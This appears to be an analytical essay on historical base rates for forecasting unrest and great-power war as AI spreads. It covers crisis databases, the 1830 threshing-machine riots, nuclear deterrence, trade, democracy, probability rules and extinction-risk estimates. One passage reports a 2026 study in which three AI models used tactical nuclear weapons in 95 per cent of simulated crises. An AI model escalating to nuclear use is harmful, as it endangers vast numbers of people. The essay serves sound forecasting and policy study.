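Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, and his colleagues have studied a much longer record. They object that earlier theories of crisis relied on a few famous cases, such as the fall of the Roman Empire and the French and Russian revolutions. *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2024) therefore covers 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age, and records which consequences followed each one, such as civil war or loss of population.

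The consequences varied so much that the researchers concluded there was no typical crisis. A society's territory, religion, administrative size and historical period did little to predict the consequences. If old crises ended in much the same range of ways as recent ones, a forecaster estimating how badly a crisis might end can use cases from many centuries. The finding does not help estimate how often crises begin.

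The database cannot supply that rate because it lists only crises and leaves out the quiet periods needed to calculate it. Goldstone and colleagues, by contrast, compared unstable countries with stable ones. The selection of cases also affects the record of how crises end, because historians suggested the cases and are more likely to call a period a crisis if it ended in disaster. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues write in *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (2026) that most past crises led to violence and institutional breakdown and that only a few societies avoided the worst. But the database may omit tensions that faded without violence, in which case the true share of averted crises is higher.

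Coding the historical records adds more uncertainty. Wand notes that premodern states often controlled their territory loosely and grew out of larger empires, which makes it hard to date their beginnings and ends. Researchers can also mistake a missing record of an epidemic for the absence of one. And 168 cases become a small sample once divided by region, period and type of outcome. *Crises Averted*, by Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, examines the successful reforms more closely, but it covers only a handful, too few to show which reforms work.

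Turchin's team interprets its cases through structural-demographic theory, which holds that falling living standards and competition for too few elite positions build up until the state breaks down. In the account by Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, inequality starts out fairly low, then reinforces itself and becomes more acute. But Goldstone and colleagues found that inequality was not significant when they added it to their model. The two results may be compatible, because inequality can build for decades, and its effects may already show up as factionalism by the time a country is two years from collapse. But a forecaster of AI-driven inequality would need to know how often inequality rose for decades without a crisis, and a list of crises leaves those cases out.

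### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Direct evidence that a technology caused unrest is rare. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied the best-known English case, the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832. Rural workers across 45 counties committed more than 3,000 acts of unrest, including arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Many of them had lost their winter work to threshing machines, which separate grain from husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold.

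Caprettini and Voth located the machines by searching advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and consulting agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of those with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with at least one. After adjustment for population, occupations and distance from the first riot, each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more incidents, compared with an average of 0.31 per parish.

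That comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they feared riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to isolate differences in machine use that were unrelated to the workers' mood. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil type had no significant relationship with unrest, which supports the idea that it affected riots through the machines.

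The soil-based estimate is far larger, at 6.4 to 6.6 extra incidents per machine. It cannot be taken literally, because with an average of 0.062 recorded machines per parish it would imply about 0.4 incidents per parish, more than the 0.31 that occurred. The simpler estimate implies that machines account for only 7 or 8 per cent of the incidents. Much of the difference between the estimates probably comes from missing data. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertised one, so each recorded machine may represent many unrecorded ones. The study gives strong evidence that machines caused riots, but their share of the total remains very uncertain.

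A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half, probably because workers could leave for other jobs. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land, which had deprived labourers of grazing for their animals. Caprettini and Voth call both comparisons suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on the smaller groups.

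The study shows forecasters of AI job losses that labour-saving technology can cause violence, and that the risk depends on whether workers can find other work. It does not show how often this happens. Caprettini and Voth chose the largest wave of unrest in English history, and estimating a base rate would also require looking at technologies that destroyed jobs without causing riots. They write that unrest from technological unemployment has so far been rare. The national total is also hard to estimate from the comparison between parishes, because riots spread between parishes, including to some without machines.

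Whether the English riots of 1830 are a good baseline for AI depends on how quickly jobs disappear. Threshing machines removed the main winter work of the largest occupational group in most English counties and created no new skilled jobs for the people they displaced. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with recent technologies, which had affected smaller groups, such as telephone operators, more gradually. The 1830s would be the closer comparison if AI removed a common occupation within a few years, and the decades since 1945 would be better if it displaced workers slowly. Voth told the American Economic Association that support for displaced workers matters whether threshers or robots take the jobs. England in 1830 had only the Poor Laws, an early welfare system already under strain, so its riot rate is probably too high a baseline for a country with generous unemployment benefits.

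The riots also stopped far short of state collapse. The army put them down, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, and institutional reform followed. The Task Force would not have counted them as an episode of instability, since they caused far fewer than 1,000 deaths and did not overthrow the government. A forecaster can use the study to raise the estimated risk of riots after rapid job losses, but would need separate evidence that such riots bring down governments.

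## Why peace held after 1945, and whether AI would weaken the causes

A count of great-power wars that starts in 1945 is a fair baseline only if whatever has kept the peace since then keeps working. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* lists four causes that researchers have proposed: nuclear deterrence, trade, international institutions and democracy. They do not all apply to the same countries. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, and only one of them was a democracy, yet the peace between them most needs explaining because a war between them would have been the third world war.

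The causes also differ in how well researchers can test them. Democracies, trade and international organisations existed before 1945, so researchers can compare their effects before and after that date, but they can't do the same for nuclear weapons, which didn't exist earlier.

### Nuclear deterrence

A state has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have one, neither gains by striking first. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their introduction to a journal roundtable on the subject, call this condition strategic stability, meaning that the rivals deter each other and neither has a rational reason to use nuclear weapons during a conflict. The capability depends mainly on weapons that are hard to find, such as missile submarines and launchers that move by road.

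Of the four causes, only deterrence clearly explains the peace between the superpowers. The political scientist Greg Cashman writes that most scholars of international relations would agree that nuclear weapons greatly reduce the chance of war between two states that both have them. But the evidence comes from a handful of pairs, and one of them, India and Pakistan, fought a small war in 1999. Cashman adds that the pattern does not extend to lesser clashes. Chinese and Indian soldiers, for example, killed one another on their disputed border in 2020. Deterrence seems to limit fighting between nuclear states more reliably than it prevents it.

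The superpowers also came close to a war, and a count of wars leaves out that risk. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American reconnaissance pilot got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot turned back before the fighters met.

80,000 Hours also suggests that technology may have made great-power war less likely but more deadly. The world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986. A forecaster who uses only data since 1945 could therefore get the frequency of such wars right and still expect far too few deaths.

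### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Several writers argue that AI could undermine deterrence by making hidden weapons easier to find. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI might make the ocean "transparent", locate every mobile launcher, or produce a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Garcia also expects AI to erode confidence in second-strike forces (*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*).

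*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates the threat to submarines with a hypothetical case in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old pace. When the US Navy then sent the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines to sea, detection technology would already be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life. Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold speed-up rather than estimate it. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make sensitive magnetic detectors easier to deploy, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough.

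The case against AI making missile launchers and submarines easy to destroy is mostly about engineering. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough to destroy it. An attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at the same time, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. At sea, underwater drones are small, have little power and communicate poorly. Watching even the narrow passages that some submarines must use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

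Those engineering obstacles protect deterrence only while they last. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed, and cites a 2017 survey as an example of expert opinion. Its average respondent expected AI to need about 45 years to do mathematical research, which AI systems are already doing. That error does not show that batteries will improve equally fast, but it is a reason not to treat the obstacles as permanent.

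If governments lost confidence in their submarines, they would probably build more weapons or put existing ones on higher alert, and a forecaster could watch for these warning signs. The number of wars since 1945 would provide no warning before a war occurred.

### Faster decisions

AI could also leave leaders with less time to think. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), this is the most significant way AI affects strategic stability. As systems detect threats and recommend responses faster, fewer people check the information, and leaders may fear that any delay will look like weakness. The report draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, so it records informed concern rather than measuring the effect.

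The standard example of the value of slow human judgement is the false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to do the same. Such a system would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones to train it on.

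AI has already sped up conventional targeting in recent wars. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that American forces made 900 strikes in the first twelve hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and that their commander credited AI with cutting some work from hours or days to seconds. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the war is weak evidence about a crisis between nuclear powers.

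The site also describes a 2026 study in which three leading AI models played through 21 simulated nuclear crises. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of them. The result is a reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but it is little evidence of how often human leaders would launch. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for those decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the principle in November 2024.

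Speed can also help, because leaders have more time to decide if AI recognises a missile launch sooner. Horowitz expects the balance between danger and benefit to change as a technology matures. At first people trust it too much, then too little, and eventually their trust matches its performance. The greatest danger comes in the first stage, so a forecast for the next ten years should be more pessimistic than one for the 2050s.

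The threats to submarines and to decision time also reinforce each other. Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike forces have little reason to take risks with AI, while those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be tempted to automate. If AI made submarines easier to find, more states would feel vulnerable.

### Trade

Countries that trade with each other have a reason to avoid war, because they would lose that trade. In *The Kantian Peace*, Oneal and Russett (1999) tested this idea alongside Immanuel Kant's other conditions for lasting peace, representative government and a federation of states. Using data for 1885 to 1992, they found that trade, democracy and shared membership of international organisations all made militarised disputes less likely, and that these effects were not confined to the Cold War.

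In 2003 the same two researchers estimated that moving a pair of countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence cuts the risk of a fatal dispute by 32 per cent. That is too small a reduction to explain the Long Peace on its own. On Siverson and Ward's list, the rate of wars between major powers fell by about 74 per cent after 1945. Fatal disputes and wars between major powers are different events, but even if the estimate applied to both, trade would explain less than half of the fall. It could explain almost none of the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, which traded little with each other.

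The estimate may also be too high. Countries that trade heavily tend to be rich, democratic and members of the same organisations, which makes the effects hard to separate. When other researchers added measures of monetary and financial ties to the analysis, those measures were usually significant, while trade and especially joint democracy became marginal or insignificant. World trade was also at a record high just before the First World War.

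Trade matters more for the United States and China than it did for the United States and the Soviet Union. By 2003 trade between the United States and China was close to the 90th percentile, and Russett and Oneal estimated that its growth had cut their risk of conflict by 27 per cent. 80,000 Hours notes that the two countries are increasingly competing over trade and AI, so some of that protection may now be disappearing.

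AI could weaken trade's effect on peace by making countries need one another less. Pruet and colleagues cite as a precedent the Haber-Bosch process, a German method of making ammonia that reduced Germany's reliance on imported saltpetre for explosives. Researchers now use AI to look for substitutes for rare earth elements, and a country that found them would lose less by fighting its supplier. Hendrycks and colleagues expect economic power to depend increasingly on AI chips instead of population, because AI agents can do the work of skilled employees.

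Dependence on chips made in Taiwan could make war either less or more likely. As long as rivals depend on the factories there, a war over the island would hurt all of them, which is the usual argument for peace through trade. But if leaders believe that chips decide which country will dominate, the factories also become worth fighting over. The 32 per cent estimate comes from decades of ordinary trade, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

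### Democracy and the need for soldiers

Democracies have hardly ever fought one another. *Does Democracy Cause Peace* (Ray 2014) traces the modern statistical claim to Dean Babst, who found that "no wars have been fought between independent nations with elective governments" from 1789 to 1941. The record is impressive, but its early years are weaker evidence because there were few elected governments and so few pairs that could have fought. The test has become much harder since 1945, as the share of countries that are democracies has risen from under 10 per cent to about half.

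Democracy helps explain why France and Germany have stayed at peace, but it cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did, and it offers no protection against a war with China or Russia today. If AI weakened democracy, forecasts of great-power war would mainly need to add new pairs of countries that might fight, such as a democracy and a former democracy.

One proposed reason for the democratic peace is that voters and soldiers bear the burden of war and can punish leaders who start one. AI might reduce that burden. National security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues warned that it could make war less politically damaging for leaders and normalise "riskless warfare". They also feared that governments would use AI to suppress dissent or manipulate people into supporting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance could even make a totalitarian regime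 impossible to remove.

So far, machines have not kept casualties low in a large war. Ukraine reportedly had the capacity to build nearly five million drones in 2025, yet the war there has killed or wounded an estimated one million people, perhaps because both sides have drones. The fear that machines will let states fight without risking their own soldiers applies better to a strong state attacking a weak one, so it is a stronger reason to raise forecasts of small interventions than of war between great powers.

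### Institutions, verification and intelligence

International organisations give states a place to bargain and a way to punish aggressors together. Russett and Oneal found that countries with more shared memberships had fewer disputes, although the effect was smaller than that of trade or democracy. Part of this link probably exists because countries that expect to stay at peace are more willing to join the same organisations.

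The United Nations could not restrain the superpowers by force, since each could veto any Security Council action. It may have helped by supporting the norm against conquest, which affected smaller states most. Agreements between the two rivals probably did more to prevent accidents. For example, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for encounters between their navies. But it came ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so it cannot explain why peace held until then.

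Garcia warns that military AI without common rules could eventually undermine the institutions that helped prevent great-power war for eight decades. A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has met since 2017 without producing a binding agreement. In November 2025, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution on such weapons. But the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, and these are the three countries whose restraint would matter most in preventing a great-power war.

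AI may also help institutions settle civil wars. United Nations mediators have used it in Libya, Yemen and other countries to gather the views of many more people than they could interview. But Vision of Humanity estimates that spending on such projects is between 0.01% and 0.1% of investment in leading AI systems.

AI could steady relations between great powers by giving them better intelligence about each other. States that cannot see what a rival is doing may attack out of fear, which is one reason arms-control treaties included transparency measures. Pruet and colleagues accept that AI could improve a government's understanding of its rivals, but warn that this may also make the government confident enough to start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI could produce elaborate deceptions, which would make good information harder to recognise. No one has measured whether the stabilising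 or destabilising effects are stronger.

Secrecy would also make a treaty limiting AI harder to verify than the treaties that limited nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and submarines, but Pruet and colleagues think a rival might find it impossible to detect a scientific advance made inside a small data centre.

### A decisive lead for one state

Even if all the causes of peace remained in place, war could still break out if one state expected another to gain a permanent advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe two countries, one leading in AI and one permanently behind. The one behind will attack if it expects to lose more by waiting than by fighting. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, it loses little by waiting and has no reason to attack. If a small lead suddenly becomes decisive, it may expect waiting to be worse than war.

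The Federation of American Scientists stresses that leaders act on what they expect AI to become, so the AI race could cause instability before anyone builds a superintelligent system, meaning one far better than people at nearly every cognitive task.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents for a preventive attack. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, but two cases are too few to be reassuring. Even if each attack had been 50 per cent likely, there would have been a one-in-four chance that neither happened.

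Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of attack could keep the peace. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, no state would seek dominance through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres. The threat works only if rivals can find the project in time. Satellites could spot a giant government compound, but not the hidden advances that worry Pruet and colleagues.

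Even a working system of this kind would change the baseline. Nuclear deterrence rests on weapons that nobody has used in war since 1945, but states might have to carry out some sabotage to make the threat of it believable. A forecaster who expects this arrangement should therefore allow for more clashes between great powers than the postwar record contains, even if the chance of a world war stays the same.

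### The early Cold War as a parallel

Writers who expect AI to change international security compare it with different periods. Pruet and colleagues suggest that the closest parallel may be the first years of the Cold War, when a group of powerful new technologies forced governments to rethink security. That rethinking took decades, and they acknowledge that the world also needed "a great degree of luck". Hendrycks and colleagues use the whole nuclear age, from the physics of the 1930s, through the first attempts at a nuclear monopoly, to mutual assured destruction.

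Either choice affects a forecast, because a period chosen for its technology also reflects the politics of the time. The years just after 1933 include the deadliest war on record, which nuclear physics did not cause. A baseline for the early Cold War, say 1945 to 1962, has one great-power war in 18 years, the Korean War, by the Correlates of War classification. That is close to the rate of one every 14 years before 1945, and about three times the rate from 1946 to 2000. But a single war in 18 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every three years to one every 700.

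The comparison is useful because it covers the years when the causes of the later peace were still weak, before both sides had large forces that could survive an attack and before they had agreed rules for managing crises. If AI upsets deterrence, the world could return to similar conditions, and those years would be a better guide than the calmer 1970s or 1990s.

But it leaves out much of the present world. Greitens (2026), in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*, notes that the concept of strategic stability comes from a contest between two powers. The United States now has to deter both Russia and China, and a weapon built to reassure one may alarm the other. Washington and Beijing also trade far more than Washington and Moscow ever did. In that respect they resemble Britain and Germany before 1914, whose heavy trade did not prevent war.

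AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies build the leading systems, whereas governments paid for and owned the first nuclear weapons. Pruet and colleagues put American private investment in AI at more than 100 billion dollars in 2024, compared with an American military research budget of about 140 billion dollars in 2025. A president in 1950 could decide how many bombs to build, but today's leaders have much less control over how quickly AI advances.

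Finally, forecasters who choose the early Cold War as a baseline already know that it ended without a nuclear war. If the pilot of October 1962 had flown a little further and set one off, nobody would now offer those years as a model of how to manage a dangerous technology. A forecaster who uses the period should count its close calls as well as its wars.

### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". The Federation of American Scientists summarises their view as being that AI may matter as much as steam or electricity, but that its effects will arrive over decades, as organisations learn to use it. Electricity raised productivity substantially only after factories reorganised around it. Current AI systems also fail unpredictably on tasks that look easy, which slows their use where errors have serious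 consequences.

If they are right, no state is likely to gain a sudden decisive lead, and rivals will have time to protect their submarines and negotiate rules. The Federation expects competition would then look like ordinary rivalry over technology, with export controls, industrial policy and espionage. The causes of the postwar peace would mostly survive, so a recent baseline would be reasonable.

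The slow spread of a technology does not guarantee peace, though. Pruet and colleagues note that steamships and quinine extended the reach of European armies, and that the telegraph let governments command distant forces almost in real time. These technologies took decades to spread, and Project Mars records more new wars per year in the nineteenth century than in any later period. Steam did not cause all those wars, but the comparison with steam and electricity only supports a forecast that change will be gradual, not that war will be rare.

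Armed forces also adopt AI at a different speed from the rest of the economy, and the speed varies between weapons. The Pentagon made its Maven targeting system a formal programme in 2023, and American forces were using it in a major war by 2026. But Horowitz considers the use of AI in nuclear forces too recent to provide any evidence of its effects. The argument that AI will spread slowly is therefore weakest for conventional war, where AI is already in use, and strongest for the nuclear systems on which peace between the great powers has most depended.

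## How the chosen years change a calculated probability

After judging how long the causes of peace will last, a forecaster still has to calculate a probability from a list of past wars. The result depends on which years the forecaster includes, and at least as much on what counts as a war.

### Any large war between states

Suppose large wars begin at a constant average rate of one every g years. Ten years then contain 10/g of them on average, and the chance that they contain none is e^(−10/g), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one is therefore

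1 − e^(−10/g)

Clauset's counts of interstate wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths give four values of g, depending on the years.

| Years counted | Large wars begun | Average gap (g) | Expected in ten years | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years | 0.8 | 54% |
| 1823–2003 | 24 | 7.5 years | 1.3 | 73% |
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years | 1.6 | 80% |
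| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years | 3.7 | 97.5% |

The chance of a large war in the next ten years is slightly over half with the postwar baseline and almost three in four with the whole series. The last row covers an exceptionally violent period, so it suits only a forecaster who expects AI to bring back conditions like those of 1914 to 1939.

The percentages understate the difference between the rows, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. Over a single year, the 1914–1939 rate gives a 31 per cent chance of a large war, about four times the 7.5 per cent given by the postwar rate. Over ten years, the higher probability is less than twice the lower one. In long forecasts of fairly common events, the choice of baseline therefore affects the probability much less than it affects the expected number of wars.

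The postwar figure is also uncertain because it rests on only five wars. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ten-year chance runs from 23 to 84 per cent, which includes the results for 1823–1939 and for the whole series.

### A war between great powers

Great-power wars are rarer, so the choice of years matters more. 80,000 Hours starts from the past 500 years, which had about two great-power wars per century. That rate implies a chance of about 2 per cent a year, or 18 per cent per decade.

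The figure of two per century covers only what Jack Levy calls general wars, in which at least two-thirds of the great powers take part and more than 1,000 people per million die in battle. Levy counted ten in five centuries. He also compared seven studies of such wars. They average only 1.5 per century, partly because one does not count the Second World War, and at that rate the chance per decade falls to 14 per cent.

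Since 1945 there have been no general wars, and a base rate of zero would imply that one is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this problem. After s events in n years, the rule puts the chance of an event in the next year at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any data, that every yearly probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In effect it adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without.

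If the Korean War is not counted, there was no great-power war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/82, or 1.2 per cent a year and 11 per cent per decade. Counting it doubles the forecast to 2/82, or 2.4 per cent a year and 22 per cent per decade.

Strictly, the estimated yearly chance of war should fall after each further year without one. Starting from no wars in 80 years, the chance of ten more years without war is 81/82 × 82/83 × … × 90/91, which simplifies to 81/91. The chance of war is again 11 per cent. If Korea is included, this method gives 21 per cent instead of 22.

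The imaginary war strongly affects the estimate when the real count is zero. Another common rule, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half a war and half a quiet year instead, and gives about 6 per cent per decade, roughly half of Laplace's figure. A record with no wars can show that a risk is probably not high, but it is weak evidence of whether the risk is low or very low.

The table compares several definitions and periods. The three rows for 1946–2025 use Laplace's rule and the others use the plain frequency.

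| What counts as a great-power war | Years counted | Wars | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General war, as Levy defines it | Past 500 years | 10 | 18% |
| Great powers on both sides, Levy's list | 1495–1975 | 64 | 74% |
| Great powers on both sides, Siverson and Ward's list | 1816–1945 | 9 | 50% |
| Great powers on both sides, without Korea | 1946–2025 | 0 | 11% |
| Great powers on both sides, with Korea | 1946–2025 | 1 | 22% |
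| The United States, China, Russia or India on each side | 1946–2025 | 2 | 31% |

Moving the baseline from 1816–1945 to 1946–2025, and counting the Korean War, lowers the calculated chance of a great-power war from 50 to 22 per cent. Changing the definition of such a war has an effect at least as large. With a baseline of the past five centuries, the chance of any war with great powers on both sides is about four times the chance of a general war. With a baseline starting in 1946, the chance ranges from 11 to 31 per cent, depending on the definition.

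The last row uses the definition behind a forecast by 80,000 Hours. Its profile of great-power war, by the researcher Stephen Clare, puts the chance of such a war before 2050 at about one in three. The forecast covers any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the four named countries on each side. Two wars since 1946 meet that definition, the Korean War and the 1962 border war between China and India. Laplace's rule, applied to these two wars, gives a better than even chance of another before 2050.

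Clare's lower figure is still reasonable, because in both wars at least one of the two main opponents had no nuclear weapons, whereas all four countries have them now. But the profile starts from the two-per-century figure, which describes much larger wars than the forecast does. A forecaster who applies a base rate from one definition of war to another can get a probability several times too high or too low, even with a well-chosen period.

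### A mixture of two baselines

A forecaster who cannot decide between a long baseline and a postwar one can use both and weight them, as Clare did in a model published in 2023. Clare's "constant risk" hypothesis is that the rate of 2 per cent a year from the past five centuries still applies. The "durable peace" hypothesis is that changes since 1945 have made war less likely.

Clare first weighed the two hypotheses without considering the length of the peace. Clare gave constant risk 65 per cent, mainly because states still compete without a world government to settle their disputes, and durable peace 35 per cent. The next step was to account for the 77 years from 1945 to 2022. At a constant risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without a great-power war is 0.98^77, or 21 per cent. Durable peace made such a period much more likely, so its weight rose to 65 per cent and that of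 constant risk fell to 35 per cent.

That reversal is enough to work out the yearly risk under durable peace. The odds of constant risk against durable peace fell from 65:35 to 35:65, a factor of about 3.4. The quiet years must therefore be about 3.4 times as likely under durable peace as under constant risk, which puts their probability under durable peace at roughly 73 per cent. A yearly risk of 0.4 per cent, a fifth of the constant-risk rate, gives that result, since 0.996^77 is about 0.73.

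For the next 77 years, constant risk implies a 79 per cent chance of at least one great-power war and durable peace implies 27 per cent. The weighted average is

0.35 × 79 + 0.65 × 27 ≈ 45 per cent

80,000 Hours gives the model's chance of a war by 2050 as 22 per cent.

When Clare put 80 per cent of the starting weight on constant risk, the chance of war by 2100 rose to 55 per cent, and with 40 per cent it fell to 35 per cent. Clare thought this range was probably too narrow, and it leaves out other sources of uncertainty. If the peace were so durable that the yearly risk was zero, the same starting weights would give a 22 per cent chance. Five forecasters from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, put the chance of a great-power war this century at 23.5 per cent after discussing Clare's estimate.

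The starting weights are hard to choose fairly. Clare tried to imagine how the arguments for a durable peace would look to someone who did not know how long the peace had lasted. But scholars developed many of those arguments to explain the peace, so someone who finds them convincing may already have counted the quiet years as evidence. If so, the second step counts them again and gives durable peace too much weight.

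The definition of war also affects the mixture. Suppose the constant-risk rate were one war every 14 years, as on Siverson and Ward's list before 1945, and the durable-peace rate were again a fifth of that. The chance of at most one war in 80 years under constant risk would be less than 3 per cent, so the weight on constant risk would fall from 65 to about 6 per cent. Yet even with about 94 per cent of the weight on durable peace, the chance of a war in the next 77 years would rise to 68 per cent, because a fifth of the higher rate is still about 1.4 per cent a year.

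### How far to extend the curve

Forecasts of a war that kills most of humanity depend more on the mathematical curve that the forecaster fits to past wars than on the years counted. Clare used Braumoeller's estimates, which assume that the sizes of wars follow a power law. By those estimates, a new war has about a 1 in 200 chance of killing 30 million people in battle, nearly twice as many as the Second World War did, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing eight billion battle deaths. Clare doubled that last figure because wars also kill civilians.

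If the risk of war stays constant, a war begins every two years. About 38 would then begin in 77 years, and the chance that one of them kills everyone is about 2.3 per cent. For a durable peace, Clare assumed 80 per cent fewer wars and halved the chance that each one grows large enough to kill everyone, which gives about 0.2 per cent. The weighted average is close to 1 per cent.

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, argued that this estimate was far too high. A power law has no upper limit, but a war cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true curve must fall faster at some size. Grilo divided the number of combatants killed in each year from 1816 to 2014 by world population and kept the deadliest tenth of years. Grilo then fitted 111 types of curve to those years and took the median estimate from the 100 that fitted best, which put the chance of a war causing human extinction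 at about one in 16 trillion per year.

Grilo and Clare also disagreed about what to measure. Clare preferred deaths per war, the usual measure among scholars of war, because the years of a single war are not independent. Grilo argued that births matter for extinction. World population grew by about 2 per cent during the First World War and about 5 per cent during the Second, so a war lasting a century could kill eight billion people without ending humanity.

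That dispute had little effect on the result. When Grilo fitted a power law to the yearly shares of population, it gave an extinction risk of 0.0122 per cent a year, almost the same as the 0.0124 per cent implied by Clare's model. Nearly all the disagreement therefore came from the choice of curve and from how Grilo combined the results.

The estimate depended heavily on the method of combining the curves. Many of them fitted the data almost equally well, but the risk they implied ranged from zero to more than 1 per cent a year. The mean of the best 100 was 0.13 per cent a year, about 20 billion times the median. Other participants in the discussion favoured the mean, arguing that a forecaster should not ignore a serious risk implied by one of several plausible curves. Grilo objected that a few extreme curves then determine the answer. Clauset, who read a draft, warned that the measure of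 fit Grilo used is unsuitable for data with very rare, very large events.

Clare replied that his own estimate had been too high but that Grilo's was much too low, because it would take an implausible amount of evidence to raise a starting estimate of one in 16 trillion to a level that seems reasonable in a world with more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Grilo had offered the figure as a starting point based only on past deaths, and accepted that evidence about weapons could raise it a great deal. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare puts the chance of an extinction-level war this century between 0.025 and 1 per cent.

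Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the evidence. In the deadliest year of Grilo's data, combatant deaths were 0.15 per cent of world population, and total deaths, including civilians, were perhaps 0.3 per cent. Extinction would kill a share more than 300 times as large. Adding a century to the baseline would not close that gap. Older wars may even be a misleading guide because, as Clare pointed out, armies before the twentieth century could not fight on several continents at once with machine guns and bombers.

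The dispute matters much less for wars of a size that has already occurred, because the power law and the faster-falling curve nearly coincide within the range of Grilo's data and separate only beyond it. A forecast of whether AI will cause a war like those of the past two centuries therefore depends little on which curve is right.

### What survivors can count

Historical records may also be a poor guide to the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be here to count a war that had killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that forecasters who rely on past frequencies therefore underestimate the risk of events that could have ended humanity.

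Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, which had a probability P of happening in some past period. If it happened, humanity had a probability Q of surviving. People who are alive afterwards will find the catastrophe in their past with probability

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is lower than P whenever Q is below 1, because some of the histories that included the catastrophe have no survivors to look back. Dividing P by it gives the factor by which survivors would underestimate the risk:

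(1 − P + PQ) / Q

For a huge volcanic eruption that has an even chance of happening and that humans would have a one-in-ten chance of surviving, the factor is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5. The factor would be 1, meaning no bias, if survival were certain, and unlimited if survival were impossible, in which case past frequencies would provide no reassurance.

Even by this argument, the bias is small for most wars, because the wars in the conflict datasets never threatened human survival. If a third world war had had a 50% chance of happening during the Cold War, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it did, the factor would be only 1.06. Ćirković and colleagues mainly discuss natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and note that the distant past generally provides little statistical evidence about dangers people create.

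Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument even for events that could end humanity. Survivors should expect to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest, but their long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. Thomas shows that these effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is still a good estimate of the true rate when the record is long.

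Suppose someone flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads, and a dog in the room sometimes barks when it does. If the dog never barks during the flips, that suggests there were few heads, but it provides no further evidence once the person has counted them. In the same way, once people have counted past eruptions, the fact that none was fatal provides no further evidence about how often eruptions happen.

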